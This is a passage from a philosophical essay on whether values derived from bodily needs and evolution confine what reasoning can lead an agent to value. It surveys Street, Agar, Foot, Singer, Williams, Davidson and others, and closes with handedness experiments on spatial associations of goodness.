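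There is also no agreed definition of morality. Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, finds that researchers who study its evolution differ about what they are trying to explain. Patricia Churchland traces morality to the care that mammals give their young and their companions. Michael Tomasello traces it to cooperation between partners who regard each other as equally deserving, which hardly describes a queen bee and her workers. Hufendiek calls claims about the origin of morality *mixed claims* because they combine a historical hypothesis with an assumption about which abilities or norms make us moral. The claim that reasoning bees would have a different morality, rather than none, contains the same kind of assumption.

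### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Ruse and Wilson also use evolution to argue against moral realism. They argue that people would have the same moral beliefs whether or not there were any moral facts, so the facts are redundant. The philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives a more careful argument and is now the standard reference on the subject. It is directed against strong realism about values of every kind, the view that some truths about value do not depend on our attitudes. The argument runs roughly as follows.

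1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of human evaluative judgements.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has some relation to them.
3. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If there is a relation, the realist has to explain it by saying that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and a better one is available.
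5. Realism therefore leads either to an implausible scepticism or to bad science.

Street supports the first premise by pointing out that people in most times and places have thought that they have reason to survive, to do more for their own children than for strangers and to return favours. Hardly anyone regards another person's kindness as a reason to punish him. Creatures with the opposite judgements would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that they should kill another male's offspring, and females would not have held it against them. Street expects that our considered judgements would then have differed too, in loosely corresponding ways.

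The correspondence is loose because selection acts on judgements only indirectly, through basic evolved tendencies such as the pull a bird may feel toward feeding its chicks. Street thinks it implausible that anyone inherits a full judgement like "one ought to help those who help you", since disagreement about it probably comes mainly from culture or upbringing.

For the third premise, Street compares letting natural selection shape one's values, if selection has nothing to do with the truth about value, to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by chance. For the fourth premise, Street compares evaluative judgements to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgement that one should return a favour links a situation to a useful response, and ancestors who made the link did better. This explanation works whether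 or not the judgement is true, so it is simpler than one that also assumes independent truths about value.

Under the third premise, a realist faces the result that most of our values are mistaken. Street finds this implausible and treats it as a reason to give up realism in favour of the view that truths about value depend on our attitudes. The argument is also compatible with people revising their values. Street says that people can notice an evolved tendency in themselves, step back from it and decide to fight it, and that any full explanation of human values has to mention the large influence of reflection.

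One passage in Street does resemble the Confinement step. She argues that reflection always assesses some evaluative judgements in the light of others, so it must start from judgements we already hold. But she is answering realists who hope that reflection will correct for the influence of selection. If all our starting judgements were unrelated to the truth, comparing them with one another would not bring us closer to it. This argument places no limit on how much our values could change.

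Realists have replied to the scientific claims in both halves of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth are all flawed. *Dehorning the Darwinian dilemma for normative realism* treats evaluative judgement as a by-product of evolution, so these judgements need not have been useful in themselves. If either reply succeeds, reasoning lions and humans might have the same truths to discover. Otherwise, they have no independent truths to converge on, although they could still agree for other reasons.

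Other philosophers use evolutionary explanations to change people's values. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, describes the general form of these *debunking* arguments: some process explains why we have a moral intuition, but it is no guide to whether the intuition is true, so the intuition is unjustified. For example, disgust evolved to protect us from bad food and parasites, so it may be a poor guide to right and wrong. Hopster thinks the intuition that human interests matter more than similar animal interests is a promising target, because it benefits the people who have it. Anyone convinced by this argument would give up an evolved value after learning how it evolved.

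### Agar's species-relativism

The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses differences between species in an argument about human enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another. He applies it to *radical enhancement*, which means raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. The philosopher John Danaher set the argument out in premises on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011):

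1. Humans should pursue policies that promote or honour their values, and should not pursue policies that don't.
2. What members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. Radical enhancement may therefore create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. We should therefore not pursue radical enhancement.

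Danaher supplied the first premise, which Agar had left unstated. The conclusion needs more support, because a policy that *may* have a bad result may also have good ones. Agar appeals to the precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of a particularly bad outcome is reason enough to avoid a policy. Danaher replies that the principle can't settle the matter until Agar specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be and what people should do about it. He also asks why the boundary between species should matter so much morally, and why people couldn't adopt the perspective from which posthuman lives are valuable. Agar answers that species boundaries are more likely than cultural ones to be morally significant, though he allows that different species may share some important experiences, such as pain.

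As a claim about human beings, the view that something valuable to one species *may* lack value for another is much weaker than confinement, because it allows the two species' values to overlap a great deal. Agar also expects people who undergo radical enhancement to have different values afterwards, and perhaps to be glad they chose it. This supports Origin, because their values would change along with their bodies, but it leaves open whether an argument could have changed their values in the same way without the enhancement.

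In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) agrees with Agar that no values are objectively binding on us, but doubts that humans share a rich set of universal values by which to judge enhancement. People throughout history have valued the survival of their societies and loved their children. Blackford sees great diversity beyond some such minimum, which nobody has defined well, and suspects that some value conflicts within modern democracies are permanent.

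Blackford's main reply is that our current values already include some openness to having different ones later. A woman who decides to train as a doctor or have a child knows that she will come to care about new things and stop caring about some old ones. Children generally want to become adults, even if they sense that adults have other priorities. People may also resent the limits of being human, so human values need not include remaining human. Blackford accepts that radical enhancement would be riskier than parenthood, because nobody has been through it and can describe it, and therefore recommends small steps.

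This is a good reply to Agar, whose argument depends on our present values favouring staying much as we are. It is weaker against the confinement claim, because doctors and parents have familiar human values, and a defender can say that the wish to develop new values is itself a human value. But openness removes one possible obstacle to reflection, since an open person who met a good argument for an unfamiliar value would have no standing reason to reject it for being unfamiliar.

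### Goodness as a way of life

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Michael Thompson connect species and value in another way, which goes back to Aristotle. Thompson considers sentences like "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence describes how mayflies live rather than what usually happens to them, since most die before they can breed. A set of such sentences describes what Thompson calls a life form, and the description also sets a standard for judging individuals. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective, in the same sense as an oak with weak roots.

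Foot applies this to human choices. Human beings depend on cooperation with people they cannot force to help them, so they need to be able to rely on one another's word, and Foot considers someone who breaks promises lightly defective as a human being. She does not reduce the human good to survival and reproduction, and she denies that choosing to remain childless must be a bad choice. But her standard depends on what human life is like, so rational animals that lived alone and never needed help might have no use for promises.

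On this view, what is good in a human may not be good in another animal, but this does not mean that humans can value only what is good in a human. Foot can call a cruel man defective, but he may still endorse his cruelty, so the theory has to allow people to hold values that are defective by the standard of their own life form. In John McDowell's example, a wolf that acquired reason might likewise ask why it should care how wolves live.

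It is harder to decide which parts of a way of life belong in the standard. Killing cubs is a regular part of how male lions live, and warfare has been a regular part of how many humans live. Foot would presumably leave warfare out because people don't need it to live well. But then the standard depends largely on an idea of living well, which is hard to get just from watching the species.

### Whether the species is the right unit

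Several of these examples give a single species more than one moral code. In Darwin's hive, the workers' duty is to kill their brothers and the queen's is to kill her daughters. Among Street's imagined lions, males feel called on to kill cubs and females to put up with it. Darwin also remarks that we say a pointer ought to point and a retriever to retrieve, although both are dogs. If different instincts produce different values, then sexes, castes and breeds may each have their own values.

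Ruse and Wilson insist that epigenetic rules are relative to the species, not the individual, but they allow for differences between human groups. For example, genes that affect how quickly the body breaks down alcohol vary in frequency between populations, and Ruse and Wilson think this helps explain why drinking customs differ between Europe and East Asia. They expect such genetic variation to account for only a minute part of cultural diversity, and they consider the similarities between human beings far greater than the differences. A defender of Sharing can accept all this and say that species differ from one another much more than members of the same species do. That may be true of instincts, but nobody can make the comparison for endorsed values yet, because humans are the only species known to have any.

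Species boundaries are also a poor guide to needs. Agar relies on the biological species concept, which defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. This explains why sexually reproducing animals in the wild fall into fairly distinct groups, but it wasn't designed to sort them by psychology. Dogs and wolves can interbreed, yet they live very differently. Blackford points out that people who had stopped ageing could still have children with people who hadn't, and so would remain human by this definition, however much their attitudes to death had changed.

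Species also change gradually, so no generation belonged to a different species from its parents. Modern humans and Neanderthals had children together, and biologists still disagree about whether they were one species or two. It would be strange if the answer settled whether they could have shared their values. Vague boundaries alone do not refute Sharing, since day and night are different even though dusk falls between them. But if values depend on needs and ways of life, those should define a frame, and they don't always match the boundaries between species.

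Unrelated animals can also evolve similar ways of life. The naked mole-rat, an African rodent, lives in underground colonies with one breeding queen and many workers that do not breed. If it could reason, its ideas about family duty might be closer to a bee's than to another rodent's. Ruse and Wilson explain cooperation through helping relatives and exchanging favours, and both are widespread among animals. Street suggests that chimpanzees feel some pull to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them. Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, reports that researchers disagree about whether such animals have morality, only its building blocks, or nothing like it. Even the building blocks would make intelligent social species more likely to agree on something.

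We can only speculate about how far different species' values would agree. Ruse and Wilson see no evidence that the same moral premises would help every civilised species survive, whatever planet it appeared on. Smith, in *Manifest Complexity*, suggests instead that all beings capable of reflecting on such matters might share a certain kind of moral valuation, which would give it "a curious kind of objectivity". Smith says this depends on a strong link between features of intelligent species, but one species is too small a sample to establish that link.

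There is more evidence about mammals. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values combine values common to mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian values, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven, who distinguish seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems lie mostly in older regions below the cortex, which differ less among mammals than the cortex does. Sarma and Hay wanted a starting point for AI systems that would learn human values by watching people, since a learner with a good first guess needs fewer examples.

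Sarma and Hay also suggest that many apparent conflicts of value are conflicts between *positions*, which are particular ways of satisfying a value. Suppose one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both. Sarma and Hay think many human disputes may be like this, between people who share the same mammalian values. Some surely are, but choosing a different restaurant would not settle a disagreement about whether to eat animals at all.

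If the proposal is right, many species share the inherited part of human values. The distinctively human part comes from thought and history, and history at least differs greatly between people with much the same bodies. Sarma and Hay say that mammalian values are not the same as human values, and the seven systems are not values in the sense of standards that an agent endorses. A man may be prone to rage, for example, and spend years learning not to act on it. A defender of confinement could respond that all mammals share one frame, instead of each species having its own. But lions are mammals too, so we would then share a frame with the animal that Street used to show how different our values might have been.

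## Philosophical arguments about reasoning beyond one's starting point

Bodily needs and natural selection may well explain where an agent's values start. The Confinement step is the further claim that reflection cannot take the agent outside the range of values these allow. Whether the second claim follows from the first is partly a question of logic, and two philosophers criticized a closely related argument in the 1970s.

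### Whose value it is and what it is about

Richard and Val Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), use "human chauvinism" for the view that anything nonhuman, such as a forest or a whale, has value only so far as it serves human beings. People who hold this view often think that there is no coherent alternative. The Routleys had never seen the reasoning behind that thought written down, so they wrote it down themselves:

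1. The preferences of valuers determine what has value.
2. The interests of valuers determine their preferences.
3. Valuers are human beings.
4. Human interests therefore determine what has value.

They accept that the conclusion follows. The first premise needs a small repair, since a person can prefer something that she values less. The third looks false because some valuers may not be human, but one could say "persons" instead. They think the real mistake is in the second premise, which they compare to the familiar egoist argument that people always act in their own interest because they always act on their own preferences. Most philosophers reject that argument because a person's preferences need not be for her own advantage. For example, a woman who leaves her house to a donkey sanctuary does what she prefers but gets nothing out of it.

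The same goes for groups. Plenty of oil, whale meat and electricity from uranium would suit the people now alive, yet some of them campaign for restraint, and not always for the sake of future people. The premise is therefore false if "interest" has its ordinary meaning. One could defend it by arguing that a campaigner who will never visit a wilderness still has an interest in knowing that it exists. But then "interest" covers whatever anybody values, and the conclusion is only the harmless platitude that valuers' values determine what has value.

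The abstract of *Reply to William Godfrey-Smith* suggests that value might depend on valuers as lies depend on liars. The comparison fits the Routleys' point well, because lies can't exist without liars, but most lies are about something other than the liar.

The Routleys also reject the idea that values must either serve our interests or exist independently of all valuers and be detected by some mysterious faculty. A person can be the one doing the valuing and still value a thing for its own sake. Everyone has to value something this way. If a thing matters only as a means to a goal, we can ask why the goal matters, and the answers either go on forever or stop at something people value for itself. A theory that accepts one value of this kind, such as human welfare, has no general reason to reject others.

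The argument "My body shapes all my valuing, so everything I value must serve my body" contains the same error as the second premise. But the confinement claim could be true even if that inference fails. A camera's lens limits what it can photograph, even though the camera seldom photographs itself. In the same way, human bodies might let people value glaciers and prime numbers while ruling out values that other agents could hold. The Routleys remove one reason for thinking that humans can hold only a narrow range of values, but they do not show that the range is wide.

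### Origins and limits

A second common argument infers the limits of our values from their origin. The *genetic fallacy* is judging a belief or value only by where it came from. The debunking arguments that Hopster describes avoid this fallacy by adding that the process that produced the belief or value is a poor guide to the truth. The confinement claim also needs an added premise, that whatever first gave agents their values limits what those values can become. Origins alone do not establish this premise. For example, the earliest known writing was mostly bookkeeping, but people later used writing for love poems.

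In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Wolfendale (2021) argues that many writers on embodiment confuse conditions that enable thought with constraints that limit it. Wolfendale's favourite counterexample is Smale's theorem that, loosely speaking, a sphere can turn inside out without creasing. No physical ball can do this, and at first nobody could picture it. Several mathematicians eventually worked out a way together, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. Wolfendale sees no good reason why people, aliens and AI systems could not collaborate like this, even though their bodies would differ much more.

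The example shows that a bodily origin need not limit what people can understand, but its implications for what they can endorse are less clear. Proofs bring mathematicians with very different imaginations to the same result. The disagreement about Confinement is largely about whether anything in moral reasoning can produce similar agreement.

### The wolf that asks why

John McDowell devised his reasoning wolf as an objection to theories like Foot's, which derive what an animal should do from how its kind lives. The wolf hunts with its pack, as wolves do. If it acquired reason, it could imagine doing something else, such as idling through the hunt and taking its share of the meat afterwards, and so it could ask why it should join in. Wolves in general need to hunt together, but that doesn't tell this wolf what *it* should do, since the others will probably catch the elk without it.

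McDowell argues that an animal that can follow its nature knowingly can also decline to follow it. *Detachment, Involvement, and Rationality* describes his view as the latest version of an old conviction that people can always step back from what they are doing and ask why. Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the essay, criticizes this view and stresses how much skilled activity goes on without any reasons in mind. He is surely right about catching a ball or driving to work. But the confinement claim is that people *cannot* reason their way past certain values, and the fact that they seldom try is weak evidence for it.

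A better objection is that the wolf's reasoning hasn't taken it very far from its starting point. It has stepped back from one wolfish impulse, but only because it would like a meal without the effort. McDowell also doesn't think that stepping back gives anyone a neutral standpoint. People learn in childhood to see certain considerations as reasons, and later they can criticise any of these, but only while relying on others. So critics and defenders of Confinement can agree with Street that reflection needs a starting point, and still disagree about how far from it a person can get.

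### Where an argument can lead

Peter Singer thinks that reasoning can take a person far from where they started. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares it to an escalator, because someone who takes the first step cannot know in advance where it will end. For example, people presumably learned to count because it helped them keep track of things like goats, which doesn't require a theory of prime numbers. But anyone who can count may notice that seven goats can't be split into equal groups of two or more, and reasoning can lead from there to a proof that there are infinitely many primes.

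Singer believes that ethics developed in a similar way. Animals that live in groups have disputes, and once they can talk they have to justify themselves to one another. A hunter who keeps the best cut of meat can't persuade the others just by saying he likes it. He has to offer a reason they could accept, for instance that whoever kills the deer chooses first, even though that rule may count against him next week. Natural selection could favour this kind of justification because it helps a group hold together. But people who expect reasons that don't depend on who is speaking can go on to ask why those reasons apply only within the group. "They aren't us" can then seem as inadequate a reason as the hunter's "I like it". Singer concludes that we should give equal weight to similar interests, whichever creature has them. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he drew on Henry Sidgwick's remark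 that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

Thomas Nagel's argument for impartial concern starts from one person's experience. When I have a migraine, I think there is a reason for it to stop, and it seems bad because of how it feels, not because it is mine. If I also recognise that I am only one person among many, it is hard to explain why someone else's equally bad migraine gives me no reason to act. In *The Last Word* (1997), Nagel adds that an evolutionary explanation of reasoning cannot replace reasoning, because we have to reason to assess the explanation.

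That last argument works better for logic than for ethics, because nobody can assess a theory without logic, but an egoist can assess one perfectly well. Singer's escalator also depends on consistency, which doesn't determine whether people should widen their concern or narrow it. If a man who pampers his dog and eats pork can find no relevant difference between dogs and pigs, he can become consistent by giving up pork or by caring less about the dog. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, notices something similar in the debate about abortion. Singer and his pro-life opponents agree that accepting abortion means accepting infanticide, but the opponents take this as an objection to abortion, while Singer takes it as an encouragement.

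The man could also insist there is a difference. Hopster discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that it might simply matter whether a pain belongs to a human being. Singer also has to draw a line, between creatures that feel and things that do not, and Kagan thinks this line rests on intuition too. Hopster answers that fairness supports Singer's principle, and that a racist could copy Kagan's suggestion by saying it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. I expect most readers to find this convincing.

 
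But it works because they already value fairness and already reject racism, which is just what a follower of Hume would predict.

### Starting from a desire

David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, takes this to mean that desires supply the force that moves people to act, and that reason merely directs it. I can work out by reasoning that the last train leaves at eleven, but this gives me no reason to hurry unless I want to get home. If every new aim depends on an older one, reasoning can redirect an agent's desires but cannot give it fundamentally new ones. This is the most direct argument for Confinement.

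Williams gave the idea its best-known modern form in another essay, "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family tells him he has a reason to join the army because the men in the family have always been soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams holds that Owen has such a reason only if sound deliberation could lead him from his present motives to enlisting. But he counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation, including imagining what a life would be like and working out what would satisfy a vague wish. Such deliberation can create motives as well as remove them.

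Suppose a person starts with motives S₀, deliberates from them to reach S₁, deliberates from S₁ to reach S₂, and so on. Under Hume's constraint, each set must come from the one before, but S₁₀₀ need not contain anything from S₀. Similarly, each generation of English speakers learned the language from the previous one, yet few speakers today can read *Beowulf* in the original.

On a stricter reading of Hume, all reasoning about what to want is reasoning about means, so later motives stay tied to the first. A person who wants each new thing only as a means to something she wanted earlier will drop it when it stops being useful, and all her aims will depend on her initial motives, S₀. The claim that an agent's starting point confines its values can hold only on this reading, and a defender would also have to show that S₀ itself is narrow.

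Nagel disputes the strict reading in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), with an argument much like the Routleys'. Whenever someone acts on purpose, we can say that she wanted to do what she did. But some desires, such as thirst, just come over us, while we arrive at others by deciding that we have a reason. A woman who realises that she will be hungry tomorrow wants to go shopping today, and that desire may be a result of her reasoning rather than its starting point. So even if she must have had a desire, that need not limit what reasoning can do. A Humean will say that she also has a present desire to be comfortable tomorrow, while Nagel thinks it is enough for her to see that tomorrow will be as real as today. She goes to the shop on both accounts, so her behaviour can't show which is right.

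### The human point of view

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams makes a different case against impartial reasoning. He argues that if the universe has no point of view, human beings are neither important nor unimportant in the scheme of things, but they are important to us. Someone who says that we are prejudiced in favour of human beings must also judge from some point of view, and Williams thinks that the only one available is a human one.

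Williams denies that a preference for human beings works like racism. When racists have to defend themselves, they usually add false claims about intelligence or character. But when people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help for that reason alone, without adding that humans have language. Singer would base moral concern on properties such as self-awareness instead of species membership. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human does not. We admire self-awareness, but we also care about human beings as such. And if someone says that it is simply *better* for the world to contain self-aware creatures, Williams thinks they are relying on the cosmic point of view again.

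Williams is most critical of the Ideal Observer, an imaginary being that some philosophers use as a model of impartiality. It knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. He thinks that sharing this awareness for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide their actions would annihilate the planet if they could. He considers our inability to care equally about all suffering "a condition of our existence and our sanity" rather than a bias to correct. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) makes a related objection to Sidgwick's theory, that it requires people to separate their justifications from the dispositions that make them who they are.

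Lynch and Wells (1998), in *Non-Anthropocentrism?*, go further and say that taking a non-anthropocentric ethic of nature seriously means abandoning morality itself. Williams does not make this claim. He thinks that we have reasons to extend our sympathy to other animals, and that humans are already disposed to do so, as the word "humane" suggests. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, reports Julian Savulescu's objection that Williams's case relies on a disputable internalism about reasons, the view behind the Owen Wingrave example. If Savulescu is right, Nagel's reply to Hume would also weaken Williams's argument here.

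Even if Williams is right about all of this, he has shown that nothing outside human life can certify our values. That is a claim about justification, whereas the confinement claim is about which values people can come to hold. His own science fiction example illustrates the difference. Benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies arrive and offer to rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to collaborate, for reasons they share with the aliens, and others resist. Williams then imagines the aliens concluding, fairly and on good information, that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. He says the collaborators might have to agree, and that the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

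This works as a warning only if some human beings could accept the aliens' conclusion. Anyone who did would have reasoned her way to endorsing the end of humanity, and it is hard to think of a value further from human needs. Williams believes this kind of reasoning ends in self-hatred, but he never says it is impossible, and he leaves open whether we can ultimately escape the human prejudice.

### Whether wholly alien values make sense

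Donald Davidson's work on interpretation gives a reason to doubt that there could be values outside the human range at all. In *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues against the view that whole ways of conceiving the world may differ profoundly. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he identifies a scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A wholly different scheme would therefore be a language that we could not translate at all. We could never justifiably say that its speakers had radically different beliefs, because we would not know what they believed.

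Davidson thinks that values are part of the same problem, and an example of his about mountains shows why. A climber wants to see into the next valley. The hard mountain certainly has the view, and the easy one may not. Say that she gives a value of 1 to climbing the easy mountain and getting the view, 0 to climbing it and getting no view, and ½ to climbing the hard one. If p is how likely she thinks it is that the easy mountain has the view, she should choose it when

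p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 > ½,

that is, when p is more than ½. An observer who knows how she ranks the outcomes can therefore learn something about her beliefs from her choice. An observer who has no idea what she wants learns very little, since she might be after exercise, or might hate views. To get started, an interpreter has to assume that other agents want roughly intelligible things, and the interpreter's own values are the only available guide to what is intelligible.

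A creature on another planet might carry pebbles from one end of a beach to the other. If it goes back to work after interruptions, takes a shorter path when one opens up and gives up food to carry on, we will say that it values having the pebbles there, however odd that seems. If it does none of this, and nothing else it does looks like seeking or avoiding anything, we have no more reason to say that it has values than to say that the tide, which also moves pebbles, has them.

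Philosophers disagree about how much we must share with the creature. Davidson expected enlightened people who fully understood one another to agree on their basic values. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, argues that the agreement need cover little more than formal values, such as being consistent and taking effective means to one's ends. Socialists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but they disagree deeply about what it requires. Lillehammer thinks that Davidson's theory may even allow someone to want a saucer of mud, an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, if the person's other attitudes are coherent enough. *Language and the Objectivity of Value* defends a stronger conclusion, that all thinking creatures share certain basic values and that these include ethical ones.

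On balance, Davidson's argument helps the critics of confinement only a little. It counts against the possibility of value frames that do not overlap at all, and against Ruse and Wilson's claim that one species' moral code cannot be translated into another's. But the confinement claim requires only that frames differ substantially, and two species could share the formal values while differing in nearly all their other values.

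In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel objects that there may be more in the world than we could ever recognise. People with a permanent mental age of nine could not understand Maxwell's equations, and if they reasoned as Davidson does, they would conclude that there was nothing to understand. Other beings may likewise have values that are beyond our understanding, but nobody who appeals to such values can give an example of one.

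### The gardener and the ants

A gardener who has poisoned ants for twenty years believes that hurting a dog for a trivial reason is wrong because it hurts the dog. Her brother argues that the same reason applies to ants if they can suffer, and she can't be sure that they don't. She looks for a relevant difference between dogs and ants, finds none and throws the poison away. Her body hasn't changed, and she still doesn't like ants. She now loses half her bean crop because the ants protect the aphids on it.

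The Routleys would say that the concern is hers but that it is about the ants. If her brother offered to trick her into believing that the poison was painless, she would refuse, which is hard to explain if she just wants a clear conscience, as a cynic may suspect. For Singer, the ability to reason, which once helped people to justify themselves to their neighbours, has led her to a concern that neither spreads her genes nor protects her beans. McDowell could say that her upbringing taught her to see suffering as a reason, and that she has now noticed that it applies in more cases. Davidson would add that even the neighbour who thinks she is being silly understands her, because he too avoids causing pain for no reason.

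A Humean would say that she has only learned that ants may suffer, and that she cared about suffering all along. Whether this supports Confinement depends on how we describe the value she started with. If it was concern for dogs and other appealing mammals, the argument has taken her beyond it. If it was concern for suffering wherever it occurs, she is still inside her frame, but that frame was always wide enough to include ants, even after she lost half her beans to them. Her earlier behaviour may not tell us which description is right, since she had never thought about ants this way. Both descriptions count against the view that human values must serve human needs. The second still leaves room for a limit, because it gives no reason to think that an argument could make her care where the pebbles are on a beach.

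Williams would call her change of mind an extension of a humane disposition and ask how far she means to take it. Ladybirds eat aphids, so if aphids can suffer too, her brother's argument seems to give her a reason to keep the ladybirds away. She laughs at this. Utilitarians can say that she has better uses for her time, but Williams finds such answers unconvincing and thinks they hide a more basic reaction, that there is something crazy about policing nature. If he is right, she stops here because of what human beings are like, not because she has found a flaw in the argument. But this may limit only what she is willing to do. She might still agree that a garden where nothing suffered would be better, and choose it if she could have it without giving anything up, in which case she already values it.

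## What experiments and clinical cases show about bodies and judgment

The gardener who threw away her ant poison changed her mind while her body stayed the same. Psychologists have tried roughly the reverse, altering a person's body without offering her new arguments and then looking for a change in her judgments. They might alter how well one hand works, for example, or give her something to drink. If an agent's values derive from its body, as Origin says, at least some of these alterations should affect her judgments. Clinical cases allow a similar test over years instead of minutes, because some people have lacked since birth a capacity that nearly everyone else has, such as feeling pain.

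Experiments and clinical cases are both easy to overinterpret. An experiment can shift a person's judgment for ten minutes without changing her lasting values. People with unusual bodies still grow up among other people and learn a language from them, so clinical cases don't isolate the body's effect on values.

### Left-handers and the good side of space

English speakers associate "up" with good things. This may be because happy people stand straighter, or because English speakers have heard phrases like "high hopes" and "low spirits" all their lives. Either cause would produce the same association, so finding it doesn't show which one is responsible.

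In *Embodiment of Abstract Concepts*, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto (2009) used left-handers to distinguish between two explanations for why people link good things with one side: idioms and ease of action. English idioms such as "the right answer" and "my right-hand man" favour the right, and left-handers hear them as often as anyone else, but they act more easily on their left. Left-handers should therefore link good things with the right, like right-handers, if idioms produce the association, but with the left if ease of action produces it.

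In the first experiment, 104 students in California saw a cartoon character from above, with an empty box on either side of him. They read that he was going to the zoo, and that he loved zebras and thought they were good but hated pandas and thought they were bad. Other students read the opposite. They then drew each animal in the box that seemed to suit it. Of the 19 left-handers, 14 put the good animal on the left, while 57 of the 85 right-handers put it on the right. For another 115 students, the boxes were above and below the character, and large majorities of both left- and right-handers put the good animal on top.

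Four more experiments varied the task. In the first, Dutch students did the same drawings, and only one in a hundred guessed that the study was about handedness. In the second, participants answered aloud, without using their hands. In the third, people looked at pairs of imaginary aliens, one on each side of a page, and judged which looked more honest, intelligent, attractive or happy. In the fourth, participants chose between job applicants and between products from short descriptions.

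Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, repeated the first experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries. Participants wrote the animals' initials in the boxes instead of drawing them, and many did so online.

| Experiment | People | Left-handers favouring left | Right-handers favouring right | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casasanto, drawing, United States | 104 | 74% | 67% | 5.70 (1.87–17.41) |
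| Drawing, Netherlands | 100 | 71% | 66% | 4.91 (1.42–17.03) |
| Answering aloud, Netherlands | 87 | 86% | 58% | 8.11 (0.93–70.53) |
| Judging aliens | 210 | 65% | 54% | 2.10 (0.95–4.64) |
| Hiring and shopping | 272 | 74% | 52% | 2.69 (1.25–5.76) |
| Yamada and colleagues, 12 countries | 2,222 | 58% | 61% | 2.18 (1.57–3.06) |

The rows for aliens and for hiring leave out people who chose equally often from both sides. The odds ratio divides right-handers' odds of choosing the right by left-handers' odds. In the first experiment, right-handers chose the right by 57 to 28, or about 2 to 1, and left-handers chose it by 5 to 14, or about 0.36 to 1, which gives a ratio of 5.70. Casasanto describes right-handers as nearly six times more likely to choose the right, but 67% of them did so compared with 26% of left-handers, which is only about two and a half times the rate. An odds ratio of 1 would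 mean no difference between the groups, and two of the original intervals include 1.

The larger study leaves little doubt that the effect exists, though it is much smaller than the first experiments suggested. Yamada and colleagues conclude that people form the association through their own bodily experience, not from their culture. Their data can't rule out a cultural influence in particular places, because some countries' samples included very few left-handers (India's had three). In Iran, most right-handers (77 of 138) put the good animal on the left.

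This is good evidence that a bodily trait affects how people think about something as abstract as goodness. The trait affects where people picture good things, but there is no sign that it affects which things they consider good. The experimenter told everyone which animal was good. In the alien task, a left-hander might think the creature on the left looked more honest, but both groups treated honesty as good.

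*Spatial metaphors and the design of everyday things* (Pitt and Casasanto, 2022) describes a simulated election in which left-handers were 15 percentage points more likely than right-handers to choose the candidate on the left of the ballot. A voter who learned that the ballot's layout had swayed her would presumably be annoyed, because she wanted to choose the better candidate. The effect is therefore a bias by her own standards.

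### Twelve minutes in a ski glove

The first experiments did not show whether the association comes from using one hand more easily than the other, or whether the same genes produce both the association and handedness. Casasanto suggested testing this with right-handers who lose the use of their right hand. If ease of action is responsible, they should gradually stop favouring the right.

Casasanto and Chrysikou (2011) studied stroke patients in *When Left Is “Right”*. *Are Your Values Right or Left?*, a summary by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, reports that all 13 patients had been right-handed before an injury weakened or paralysed one side of the body. The five who could still use their right hand all put the good animal on the right. Seven of the eight who now had to rely on their left hand put it on the left.

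A stroke also damages the brain, which might have changed the association directly. So Casasanto and Chrysikou asked 53 healthy right-handers to spend about 12 minutes standing dominoes on a table, two at a time, while wearing a bulky ski glove on one hand. They then took off the glove and did the zoo task in another room, among unrelated questionnaires. About three-quarters of those whose right hand had been free put the good animal on the right, while two-thirds of those whose left hand had been free put it on the left.

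Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of a cause than any comparison of left-handers with right-handers. It also raises the question of what the glove changed. De la Fuente, Casasanto and colleagues (2016), in *Motor Imagery Shapes Abstract Concepts*, had 48 right-handed students in Spain do the domino task and another 48 only imagine doing it, with their eyes closed and the gloves and dominoes in front of them. The results were identical:

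| Glove, real or imagined | Good animal on the right | Good animal on the left |
|---|---|---|
| On the left hand, worn | 16 | 8 |
| On the left hand, imagined | 16 | 8 |
| On the right hand, worn | 4 | 20 |
| On the right hand, imagined | 4 | 20 |

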